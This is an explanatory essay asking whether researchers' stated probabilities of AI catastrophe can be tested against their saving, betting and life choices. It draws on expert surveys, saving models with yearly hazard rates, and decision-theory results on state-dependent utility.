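# Can experts' probability estimates of AI catastrophe be checked against their behavior?

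## The estimates and the charge that experts do not believe them

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence think there is a real chance that it will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss. An estimate of that chance is called p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as a best guess with no scientific method behind it. Estimates range from far below 1% to 99% or more. Nobody can score them in the usual way, by counting how often the predicted event happens, so observers have looked for other checks. A common one is to compare what people say about the risk with how they live.

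People who compare forecasters' estimates with their behavior often conclude that the forecasters do not believe their own numbers. In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Mistakes in financial economics*, the economist Tyler Cowen observed that few if any of the people who warn of AI disaster buy put options, which gain value when share prices fall. He suspected that "deep down" they sense it "really won't be that bad after all". Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most probably enrich the economy but has a smaller chance of killing everyone. Chivers saw no sense in betting against the market in either case.

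The psychologist Paul Bloom describes a festival panel at which a computer science professor put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within about ten years at 99%, and was very funny about it. Bloom later asked whether he was saving for his children's education or his retirement, and the professor avoided answering. Bloom conceded that this was none of his business, but guessed that the professor did not want to admit that the forecast had no effect on how he lived.

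Some forecasters now say publicly that they believe their own estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, and put his own estimate at more than 10% within the next decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) noted that a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support such a number. That may be right, but it is a different complaint from Cowen's, because a person can sincerely believe an estimate that is badly founded.

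### What the surveys asked

One festival speaker is a poor guide to expert opinion in general. The largest body of published answers on extinction comes from AI Impacts, a research group that periodically surveys AI researchers. In October 2023 the group contacted everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title in 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

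The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought specialists in AI and other dangers together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions (*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). Its organizers offered rewards even for the long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now also surveys a standing panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's answers on catastrophe from May and June 2026.

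The most worried of these groups answered a survey in February 2026, before a summit for people who work on existential risk (x-risk). Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share their answers in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*.

| Survey | Event | Horizon | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 1,321 | 5% |
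| Same | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% |
| Same | The same outcome as in the first row | 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| Same | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, supposing machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | None | 2,704 | 5% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 29 AI experts; 88 superforecasters | 3%; 0.38% |
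| Same | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | 30 AI experts; 88 superforecasters | 12%; 2.13% |
| LEAP, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, supposing slow or rapid AI progress to 2030 | 2100 | Experts on the panel | 2% if slow; 10% if rapid |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 59 | 25% |

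Much of the gap between 0.38% and 25% comes from who answered. The summit's organizers say their sample leans toward people who had already decided that these risks were worth devoting a career to. Half of the 59 respondents answered between 14% and 50%, and nine answered 70% or more. In the discussion under the results, one critic complained that the organizers had chosen guests partly for their outlook, sent them memos arguing for it and then polled them. An organizer replied that many had probably filled in the form before reading the memos. A clearer problem is that the question does not mention AI, so a respondent worried about engineered pandemics or nuclear war would have had to count those too.

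The AI Impacts sample is much broader, though it has drawn the same suspicion. Scientific American published the objection that the survey leaned toward alarm in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is a good reply to the charge that activists drive the result, but it also makes it harder to check respondents' estimates against their behavior, because someone who has barely thought about the question may not have much of a belief for their behavior to contradict.

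Someone who gives a high estimate, such as a 5% chance of extinction, may still worry more about something else. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. An open question asked what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

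These numbers are also getting old. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still saying the results would come soon. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions differ, and neither yields a probability, but researchers seem to have become more worried since the survey that produced the 5% median.

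### How far the answers move with the question

Grace and colleagues gave random subsets of their respondents slightly different questions, so the answers can be tested for coherence. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Yet the narrower event got the higher median, 10% against 5%, and the higher mean, 19.4% against 16.2%. The same gap appeared in 2022. Adding a 100-year limit to the general question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only to 14.4%. This could be because respondents place nearly all the danger in the coming century or because they paid the limit little attention.

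Almost everyone also answered a question that asked them to assume machines will exist that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%, even though assuming such machines exist ought to raise the danger and the category includes more than extinction. Perhaps the figure was low because respondents had to split the total five ways. The forecast dates were just as unstable. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance that they could take over every *occupation* until 2116.

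The largest wording effect was among members of the public. The tournament's organizers asked a group of college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI as a percentage, and the median was 5%. Another group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

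AI Impacts doubts that anything similar distorts the researchers' answers. Someone whose real guess was one in a million but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest, which suggests that reflection does not tend to lower estimates. The rounding argument is a good reason to reject the idea that 5% stands for one in a million, but it does little to show that a respondent could tell 5% from 2%.

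Surveys that make small changes to a question's wording often change the audience too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey in which organizers at Harvard adapted the first AI Impacts question, replacing the blank with ranges and adding the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The study lists the self-selected audience, the new wording and two years of AI progress among the likely reasons for this result, but cannot separate their effects.

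The definition of the bad outcome matters even more when checking behavior, because disempowered people could still be alive, housed and drawing a pension. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which in that person's view need not make the future bad. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, gave more exact figures in the discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, who gives literal extinction about 25% if a takeover happens. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction, though Greenblatt's figure includes extinction up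 to 300 years later. A reporter could truthfully give either 35% or 9% as Shlegeris's estimate of the bad outcome.

Many warnings also come with an "if". The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes, expects humanity to lose control permanently *if* it builds superintelligence without better methods for aligning it, and says that most people could die *if* that happens. This contains no overall probability at all. To get one, a person has to weight each condition by how likely it is:

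P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | rapid progress) × P(rapid progress) + P(catastrophe | slow progress) × P(slow progress)

Suppose, for simplicity, that someone holds both of the LEAP medians for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. Their overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%, so it would be unfair to expect them to live as if it were 10%. For other people, the condition hardly matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three-quarters gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10% if human-level AI arrives. Nine in ten of the group expected it by 2040, so for most of them the conditional and overall estimates must be close.

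Careful readers also make mistakes on these points. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which more than doubles the implied yearly risk. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented one LEAP result as the panelists' own probability, although the panelists had been asked what other panelists would say. The institute corrected this after readers of its *Introducing LEAP* pointed it out.

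### Credence, expected utility and revealed preference

A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it. Their stated estimate is the probability they give an interviewer, and the dispute is about whether the two match. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so anyone arguing from behavior needs a theory of how credence relates to choice.

The standard one is expected utility. "Utility" is a number for how much a person values an outcome. To evaluate an action *a*, one takes each way the world might turn out, *s*, multiplies the person's credence in it by the utility of the result, and adds up:

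EU(*a*) = Σ p(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*)

A consistent person picks the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 2% chance of a flood next year, a flood would do $100,000 of damage, and full insurance costs $1,500. The expected loss without insurance is $2,000, so the homeowner should buy it. If the homeowner put the chance at 1%, the expected loss would be $1,000, and only someone who especially dislikes risk would pay for the insurance.

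Economists also run this reasoning backward. In the theory of revealed preference, an observer infers what people value from their choices, on the ground that people give up more when they choose than when they speak. An observer can infer beliefs in the same way. If a neighbor turns the insurance down, the observer may conclude that the neighbor's credence in a flood is below 1.5%. A credence inferred this way is called a revealed belief, and Cowen's remark about put options is an inference of this kind.

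The formula multiplies credence by utility, but the observer sees only the resulting choice. A conclusion about credence is therefore only as reliable as the observer's knowledge of everything else that affected the choice. The neighbor may fully expect a flood but also expect the government to pay for the damage, may plan to move in the spring, or may not have opened the renewal letter.

### Four readings of a mismatch

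Someone who gives a high probability of AI catastrophe may still live much like their neighbors. This has at least four possible explanations, which differ in what they imply about the estimate, though critics tend to treat such behavior as one phenomenon.

The bluntest explanation is that speakers exaggerate their probability estimates to get attention or funding, or because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy discusses people who profess that the Earth is flat and argues that some reports of strange beliefs are insincere. The motive to exaggerate seems strongest for public figures and weakest for survey respondents, whose 5% is averaged with other answers. An employee of an AI company may instead have reason to understate their estimate.

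A more charitable explanation is that the number loosely expresses worry. Inside an AI lab, according to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses the number this way is not lying, but has no definite credence near 10% that their behavior could confirm or refute. The wording effects make this plausible for many survey respondents, who seem to have come up with a figure on the spot. It is less plausible for someone like Shlegeris, who gives separate figures for takeover and extinction. If the number is loose, ordinary behavior shows that it is imprecise, but not whether the worry behind it is real.

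People can also hold beliefs that do not guide their actions. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* describes a distinction some philosophers draw between belief as a "map by which we steer", which responds to evidence and shapes conduct, and an attitude closer to make-believe, which expresses who a person is and which group they belong to. Levy is skeptical of the related proposal that people mistake their imaginings for beliefs, and thinks that the content of odd beliefs explains much of the evidence for it. Content may well matter in the AI case, because a forecast of extinction by unknown means gives a person little guidance about what to do day to day, so they follow habit and their family's expectations. This explanation fits what Cowen and Bloom say better than the accusation of dishonesty that people usually hear in it. Cowen describes worriers who voice an opinion but handle their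 money by intuition, and Bloom imagines a professor whose view does not affect his finances.

Finally, the experts' behavior may have been consistent with their estimates. Retirement savings are useful only to people who live to retire, but someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% still sees a 90% chance of a future in which they may need the money. Chivers makes a similar point about shares. Cowen answers that most bad scenarios would involve visible trouble first, so put options would pay before anyone died. Chivers and Cowen disagree about how a disaster would unfold, and an estimate of its probability can't resolve that disagreement.

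This defense weakens as the estimated probability of catastrophe rises and the predicted date gets closer. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 5% with no deadline, which is consistent with having an ordinary pension plan. But if the probability is 99% within ten years, money locked away for old age has about a 1% chance of being useful. Bloom's professor had also described how the catastrophe could happen, with an AI using bitcoin to bribe people online into making a supervirus, so the question about retirement was fair.

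## From a stated probability to the behavior it implies

Most estimates are lower than the 99% that Bloom's professor gave, or place the catastrophe later, and intuition is a poor guide to what someone who believed them would do. A critic should work out what behavior an estimate implies before looking at the person's conduct. Otherwise it is too easy for the critic to pick assumptions afterwards that make the conduct look inconsistent, or for a defender to pick ones that excuse it.

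### Turning an estimate into a yearly rate

To predict behavior from an estimate, we need a definite event and a deadline, and we have to convert a conditional estimate into an overall one. For saving, the relevant event is one after which the person's own money is useless to them. Of Shlegeris's two figures, only the 9% for extinction clearly describes such an event. An estimate with no deadline, like the 5% median in the main AI Impacts question, can't be used to predict saving unless we assume a date.

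The next step is to spread the probability over the years. If the danger is constant, with a yearly rate *h*, the chance of getting through *T* years is e^(−*hT*), the same form that actuaries use for ordinary death. Setting this equal to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the estimate, gives

h = −ln(1 − p) / T

A 20% chance over 24 years is a rate of about 0.9% a year. A 50% chance over 10 years is about 6.9% a year, and a 90% chance over 5 years is about 46%, as is the professor's 99% within ten years. Dividing 90% by five would give 18%, which is too low, because an 18% chance each year adds up to only 63% after five years. Because *h* is a continuous rate, the chance of catastrophe within any single year (the annual hazard) is lower, at 6.7% for the 50% estimate and 37% for the 90% estimate.

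Yearly risks of catastrophe can be compared with ordinary death rates. *Spending Retirement on Planet Vulcan* (Milevsky and Huang, 2011) uses a formula for death rates fitted to people who draw pensions. The formula gives a yearly death rate of roughly 0.9% at age 66, 6.9% at 85, and 46% at 103. People of 66 still look after their savings, so nobody should expect a forecaster who says 20% by 2050, a similar yearly risk, to stop looking after theirs.

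### What the rate does to saving

Yaari (1965) introduced the standard model of saving under an uncertain lifespan in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. In this model, the risk of death works like extra impatience because the death rate adds to the rate at which a person discounts later enjoyment, as Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012) explain in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) treat the risk of extinction the same way in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

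Write ρ for ordinary impatience, *r* for the return on savings after inflation, and γ for how much the person dislikes uneven spending (economists call it relative risk aversion). With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose spending has halved. The best plan is then to spend a fixed share of wealth every year:

spending / wealth = [ρ + h − (1 − γ)r] / γ

With ρ = 2%, *r* = 4% and γ = 2, a person who sees no danger spends 3% of their wealth a year. The three estimates raise this to about 3.5%, 6.5% and 26%.

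The formula divides *h* by γ, so the share of wealth spent each year rises by only half of *h*. A cautious person holds back because they might survive and be poor. Milevsky and Huang call the same caution in retirees "longevity risk aversion". In their model, a retiree with γ = 4 spends as if the most likely age of death were about 102, when it is 89. With γ = 4 in the AI case, the no-danger share is 3.5%, and the three estimates raise it to 3.7%, 5.2% and 15%. With γ = 1, they raise it from 2% to 2.9%, 8.9% and 48%. An observer who doesn't know how cautious a person is therefore can't tell whether someone who spends 9% of their wealth a year is alarmed or just not very cautious.

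The formula makes the strong assumptions that the person lives forever unless the catastrophe comes, earns no wages, holds only a safe asset and doesn't care about heirs. Ignoring heirs matters less here than in an ordinary saving problem. A parent who may die young has a reason to keep saving for their children, but extinction would kill the children too.

Wages matter more. A worker with $100,000 saved might expect to earn $80,000 a year for 30 more years. At a 4% return, those wages are worth about $1.4 million today, and the model applies its spending share to the total of about $1.5 million. With no danger, the worker saves about $35,000 of each year's pay, a high figure because the model assumes an endless retirement. With a 20% chance of catastrophe over 24 years, the worker saves $28,000, which is a fifth less, although spending rises by only half a percent of wealth. Someone with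 access to the worker's accounts could measure that drop, but the amounts saved by colleagues on the same salary often differ by more.

### Danger that ends at the deadline

The implied behavior depends most on the assumption that the risk stays constant over time. If it does, a person who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years must also give 75% within twenty. Many forecasters would not accept this. They may think that the risk is highest when very powerful AI arrives, and that it mostly goes away if humanity survives that period. In that case, survivors would still need money for a long life.

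The model can handle this case. Let *k* be the spending share from the formula above and *k*₀ the 3% that applies once the danger has passed. The right share at the start is

spending / wealth = 1 / [(1 − e^(−kT)) / k + e^(−kT) / k₀]

The table compares the two cases. It also gives the share of wealth whose loss would hurt the person as much as the mistake of ignoring the danger and spending 3%.

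| Estimate | Share spent, danger continues | Share spent, danger ends at deadline | Cost of ignoring it, danger continues | Cost of ignoring it, danger ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in 24 years | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% in 10 years | 6.5% | 4.0% | 29% | 1% |
| 90% in 5 years | 26% | 8.4% | 78% | 11% |

In the middle row, someone who gives even odds of extinction within ten years, and expects safety after that if humanity survives, should spend 4% of their wealth a year instead of 3%, but loses almost nothing by staying at 3%. If the same person thinks the danger will continue, ignoring it is as bad as losing over a quarter of their wealth. An estimate of "50% within ten years" fits both views, so a critic has to ask what the person expects after year ten.

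Forecasters will also revise their estimates as news arrives. Huang and colleagues studied retirees whose death rate changes unpredictably and who adjust their spending as they learn about it. For γ above 1, these retirees should start out spending slightly more than retirees with the same survival odds but a predictable death rate. That result comes from ordinary mortality, and news about AI could be much more abrupt.

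### Abundance, job loss and the value of a saved dollar

AI could make saving pointless by causing extinction, but also by making everyone so rich that they don't need savings. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that an extra dollar could be worth nothing either after extinction or in an economy without scarcity. Chow and colleagues add that the prospect of fast growth should by itself make people save less, since they expect to be richer later.

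Job loss has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* bases its argument on diminishing returns to labor. In a simple model, output is *AL*^*a* *K*^*b*, where *L* is labor, *K* is capital and *A* is the level of technology. The wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If *a* is 0.6 and AI workers multiply the labor supply by 100 while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls by 84%. Better technology or more capital could offset this, and Epoch AI admits that the argument is not airtight. But people who find it plausible have a strong reason to own assets rather than rely on their labor alone. Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to take over labor income and to favor those who already hold capital. These households save more in the years before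 the AI arrives.

The effects of these possibilities on saving can cancel out. Suppose someone gives 20% to extinction, 20% to abundance, 15% to losing their job and living on half their normal spending, and 45% to an ordinary future. With γ = 2, a saved dollar is worth nothing in the first two cases, four times its normal value in the third, and its normal value in the fourth. On average it is worth 0.15 × 4 + 0.45 = 1.05 times its normal value, so this person should save slightly more than someone certain of an ordinary future. Moving ten points from job loss to the ordinary future lowers the average to 0.75, and the person should then save less. The estimate of extinction is 20% both times, so it doesn't determine whether the person should save more or less.

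High investment returns could lead people to save more or less. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* suggests that $1,000 is probably worth saving today if it could become $1 million by 2040. In the formula, however, a higher return makes anyone with γ above 1 spend *more* today, because they need less saved to be comfortable later. The essay avoids this result by assuming that there will be categorically better things to buy. Chow and colleagues discuss the same exception, in which new goods can keep extra money valuable however rich people become.

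### Advice on retirement saving

Much public advice about AI and retirement saving responds to Elon Musk's prediction that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that people won't need to save for retirement. *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026) argues that if the AI boom instead ends in a market crash, governments will struggle to pay promised benefits and private savings will matter a great deal. Schrager concedes that saving would be pointless if AI killed everyone, but does not think this possibility should dictate anyone's retirement strategy. That is good advice for someone who gives extinction a percent or two, but it can't be right at every probability, and Schrager offers no threshold above which it stops applying.

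*Rational retirement plans* argues, on the contrary, that money put aside for 20 or more years has almost no expected benefit if the likely outcomes are doom and abundance. A commenter objected that savers can spend the money sooner if circumstances change. In the United States, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, emptying a retirement account early takes about a week and incurs a 10% penalty plus the tax due. After some years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. Paying into such an account is therefore weak evidence that someone expects to reach old age. Mowshowitz thinks extinction from AI is very likely if AI powerful enough to cause it arrives reasonably soon, but he still advises people to save most of what they would otherwise have saved.

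A simple rule of thumb is to estimate the chance that AI will *not* have made savings pointless by the time one retires, and to save that fraction of the normal amount. For the worker with an $80,000 salary, a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would halve saving under the rule. In the model, the worker saves 44% less if the danger ends after those ten years, but saves nothing and starts drawing on the $100,000 if it continues. The rule also ignores job loss, so people whose work AI could soon do would probably save too little by following it.

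### Planning for the worlds in which one survives

Some people argue that a forecaster should plan as if the catastrophe will not happen. In *Personal AI Planning* (2024), the software engineer Jeff Kaufman reasons that most futures with extremely capable AI look either very good or very bad, and that if everyone ends up rich or dead, it will hardly matter how carefully one person saved. He concludes that people should plan for futures in which AI is only about as transformative as the internet, because their personal decisions matter most in those futures.

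This is correct about what savings will do later, but it leaves out the enjoyment given up now. A dollar spent this year gives enjoyment whether or not the world ends afterwards, while a dollar saved is useful only if the saver survives. The right comparison is between the full value of spending today and (1 − *p*) times the value of spending later. The saving model already makes this comparison, which is why it includes *h*. Planning *only* for survival means setting *h* to zero, and the last two columns of the table show the resulting loss. The loss is trivial for someone with a 20% estimate but enormous for someone who expects 90% within five years and continuing danger.

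Mowshowitz has a better argument for a normal life, which is that living as if there were no tomorrow may be fun for a week or a month, but not for years. Being unprepared for an ordinary future is also stressful now, and it worries one's family and employer. The model's γ accounts for the diminishing returns to extra spending, but the model has no term for peace of mind. Adding one would move its prediction closer to ordinary behavior.

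The same reasoning applies to debt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects AI that can do everything people can to arrive by 2050 and almost certainly kill everyone. Mowshowitz argues that even someone who shares this view should not borrow heavily, because the loan may well come due first. If a 90% chance of catastrophe is spread over 25 years at a constant rate, the risk is about 9% a year, and the borrower has a 40% chance of being alive when a ten-year loan falls due.

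### Children, health and careers

Outside finance, the basic formula is simpler: a benefit that arrives in *n* years keeps a fraction e^(−*hn*) of its value. The timing of the benefits therefore matters more than how important the decision feels.

Critics often bring up the decision to have a child, which is among the most important people make. If the danger is constant, a child born today has an 85% chance of avoiding the catastrophe until age 18 under the 20% estimate, 29% under the 50% estimate and practically none under the 90% estimate. Whether this is a reason not to have the child depends on what the parents value. Mowshowitz thinks children make the world better even if it then ends, and would rather exist for a while than never. Someone who agrees could give a very high estimate and still want a baby. Kaufman suggests asking how much of one's wish for a child depends on distant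 things, such as seeing them grow up and have children of their own, and concludes that AI might be a reason either to wait or to start sooner. Because people disagree about whether a high estimate should make someone more or less likely to have a child, the decision can't be used to check the estimate. Julia Wise's *Raising children on the eve of AI* also warns that it would be corrosive if going childless became a way for people in the field to show dedication. Childlessness would then also be a poor test of sincerity, since people would start to choose it for show.

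Health decisions vary more. If the danger continues, a preventive treatment that pays off in 30 years keeps 76% of its value under the 20% estimate but only about 12% under the 50% estimate. Exercise that makes a person feel better this month keeps nearly all its value. An observer can also misread the motive. Kaufman is slightly more willing to put up with wrist and joint trouble than to have treatment that is unpleasant now and pays off later, out of hope that medicine will soon improve faster than it has.

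Long training should be among the first plans to lose its appeal as someone's estimate rises. Someone who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and is considering a ten-year path to becoming a surgeon, has only an even chance of ever practicing. The value of work that might reduce the danger depends instead on how much one person can change the probability. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in ten million saves 800 lives in expectation, whether the starting estimate is 5% or 50%. Mowshowitz accordingly says that people need far less certainty to devote their time to the problem than to take on debt. A career change is therefore the one large adjustment we could expect from people with even a modest estimate, but only if they have relevant skills and are willing to give up other things for strangers, so a dentist who gives 10% and remains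 a dentist is not being inconsistent.

### Which estimates should show

A reasonable standard for a visible change in behavior is that a person doubles the share of wealth they spend each year, from 3% to 6%. Smaller changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between savers. With a ten-year deadline, a person would meet that standard if they put the probability of catastrophe by then at about 45%, assuming the danger continues past the deadline, or about 81%, assuming it ends there.

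Most published estimates fall far short of this. For someone with $1 million who would otherwise spend $30,000 a year, a 5% chance of extinction over 100 years justifies about $260 of extra spending a year. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and a 10% chance would justify about $5,300 extra a year. Estimates like these do predict some less noticeable choices. Someone who holds one might avoid tying up money for decades, which Kaufman now wonders whether installing solar panels did. They might also visit the places on their wish list a little sooner. But people could make these choices for many other reasons.

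When someone puts the probability of catastrophe within ten years between roughly 45% and 80%, the model's prediction depends on what they expect after the deadline and how much they fear losing their job. A critic who hasn't asked about either can't justifiably call that person inconsistent. These details hardly matter for Bloom's professor, at 99% within ten years. Under the model, the professor should spend about 26% of their wealth in the first year if the danger continues after the ten years, and 17% if it ends. Making the professor more cautious, with γ = 4, lowers these shares to about 15% and 9%, but even 9% is two and a half times the 3.5% that the same person would spend without the danger.

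## Why choices mix belief with the value of money

The saving model predicts a choice from a credence. A critic who looks at an expert's finances has to infer the credence from the choice, which is harder because the choice also depends on utility. Someone who turns down a bet that pays out after an AI catastrophe may think the catastrophe is unlikely or that the winnings would be useless. Economists call the difficulty of separating such explanations the identification problem, and offering more bets of the same kind doesn't solve it.

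### Bets as a measure of belief

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in works published in 1931 and 1937, proposed measuring a person's belief by the bets they would accept. If someone will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, their credence in rain is 30%. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes, this approach treats money as an objective measure of value, so a dollar has to be worth the same to the bettor whether or not it rains.

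The statistician Leonard Savage relaxed part of this assumption in 1954. In his theory, an extra dollar can matter less to people the more money they have. If a person's choices obey a short list of axioms, an observer can work out from them a single probability for each event. But the theory still assumes that the person values money the same way whichever event occurs. This causes no problem for an event like rain, but the assumption fails when the value of money to the person depends on the outcome, which economists call state-dependent utility.

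### The husband and the operation

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in a letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) retells the letter's central example. Mrs. Smith is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either kill or cure her. Her husband, a surgeon, knows the procedure, and she wants his real opinion of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to find it out by offering him bets. But money may have a quite different value to Mr. Smith if his wife dies.

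Suppose he privately gives her even odds of surviving. If her death would leave him so downhearted that he enjoyed every dollar half as much, he would bet as if her chance of dying were one in three. If it would leave him so devastated that no sum mattered to him, he would pay nothing for a bet that pays out if she dies, and he would look certain that she will live. In both cases his choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist could not tell from them that his beliefs differ from the odds he bets at.

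Other reactions can be detected from Smith's bets. Suppose widowhood would make him cautious, so that he valued a sum of money at its square root if his wife died and at face value if she lived. He would rather have a $100 prize depend on one particular kind of success, to which he gives a 10% chance, than on her death, to which he gives 50%. With a $9 prize he would choose the opposite, so an observer who offered him both prizes would notice the inconsistency. If grief would make wealth a burden to him, his bets would imply that her death is less likely than an impossible event.

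Baccelli's other example is closer to the AI case. A foreigner who wants to predict an election consults a local expert, who believes that a certain candidate will win but considers this such an irreversible disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. Her bets would therefore mislead the foreigner about the election. An AI researcher who expects human extinction is in the same position.

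Savage suggested describing the prizes more fully, so that "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has survived" count as different prizes. But under the theory, Smith would then have to rank bets that nobody could offer, such as one that delivers "$50 and she has survived" even if the operation kills her. Savage admitted to Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

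### The same choices fit any probability

A short calculation shows how little choices reveal. Let *p* be a person's credence in a catastrophe, and let *u* and *v* be the utilities they would get from some bet with and without one. They value the bet at

*p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × *v*

Now pick any other probability *q* between 0 and 1. Multiply every utility after a catastrophe by *p*/*q*, and every other utility by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). A second person with credence *q* and these new utilities values the bet at

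*q* × (*p*/*q*)*u* + (1 − *q*) × [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]*v*

The *q*'s cancel, and the result is the same as before. This holds for every bet, so the two people always make the same choices, and an observer could not work out which credence belongs to whom even from a complete record of those choices.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives this proof in general form and illustrates it with a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But her indifference fits a 10% chance equally well, provided money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

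Either account is enough to predict which other policies the woman would buy. But as Tsakas points out, an observer needs to know her actual belief to predict whether she will book a vacation for next summer. Anyone who wants to use an AI expert's credence as evidence about the danger also needs to know what the expert actually believes.

### What a bet on AI catastrophe would show

Write λ for the value of an extra dollar after a catastrophe, relative to its value if there is none. Suppose a person stakes *q* dollars to win a total of $1 if the catastrophe happens, and both sides settle up afterwards. The person gains 1 − *q* with probability *p*, in a world where money is worth λ times as much, and otherwise loses *q*. They are indifferent when *p*λ(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*, which gives

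*q* = λ*p* / (λ*p* + 1 − *p*)

An observer who ignores λ will mistake *q* for the person's credence. Paying the person for an accurate forecast doesn't avoid the problem. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, derives the same relation for this case: the reported odds equal the person's true odds multiplied by the relative value of money.

| λ | A credence of 30% looks like | A bettor who looks like 4% really has |
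|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 | 30% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 81% |
| 0 | 0% | (impossible) |

When λ = 0, as with extinction, the payout is worthless, so anyone who is not completely certain of the event looks like a complete skeptic. Bets settled after the event therefore can't measure belief in extinction. Paying the believer in advance avoids this problem.

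The value of λ can also be above 1, although defenders of the forecasters tend to assume it is below 1. If a catastrophe would leave people alive but able to spend only half as much, λ is 4 for someone with γ = 2 in the saving model. A bet that pays out after the catastrophe then works like insurance, and a person who buys it may seem to think a catastrophe is more likely than they actually do.

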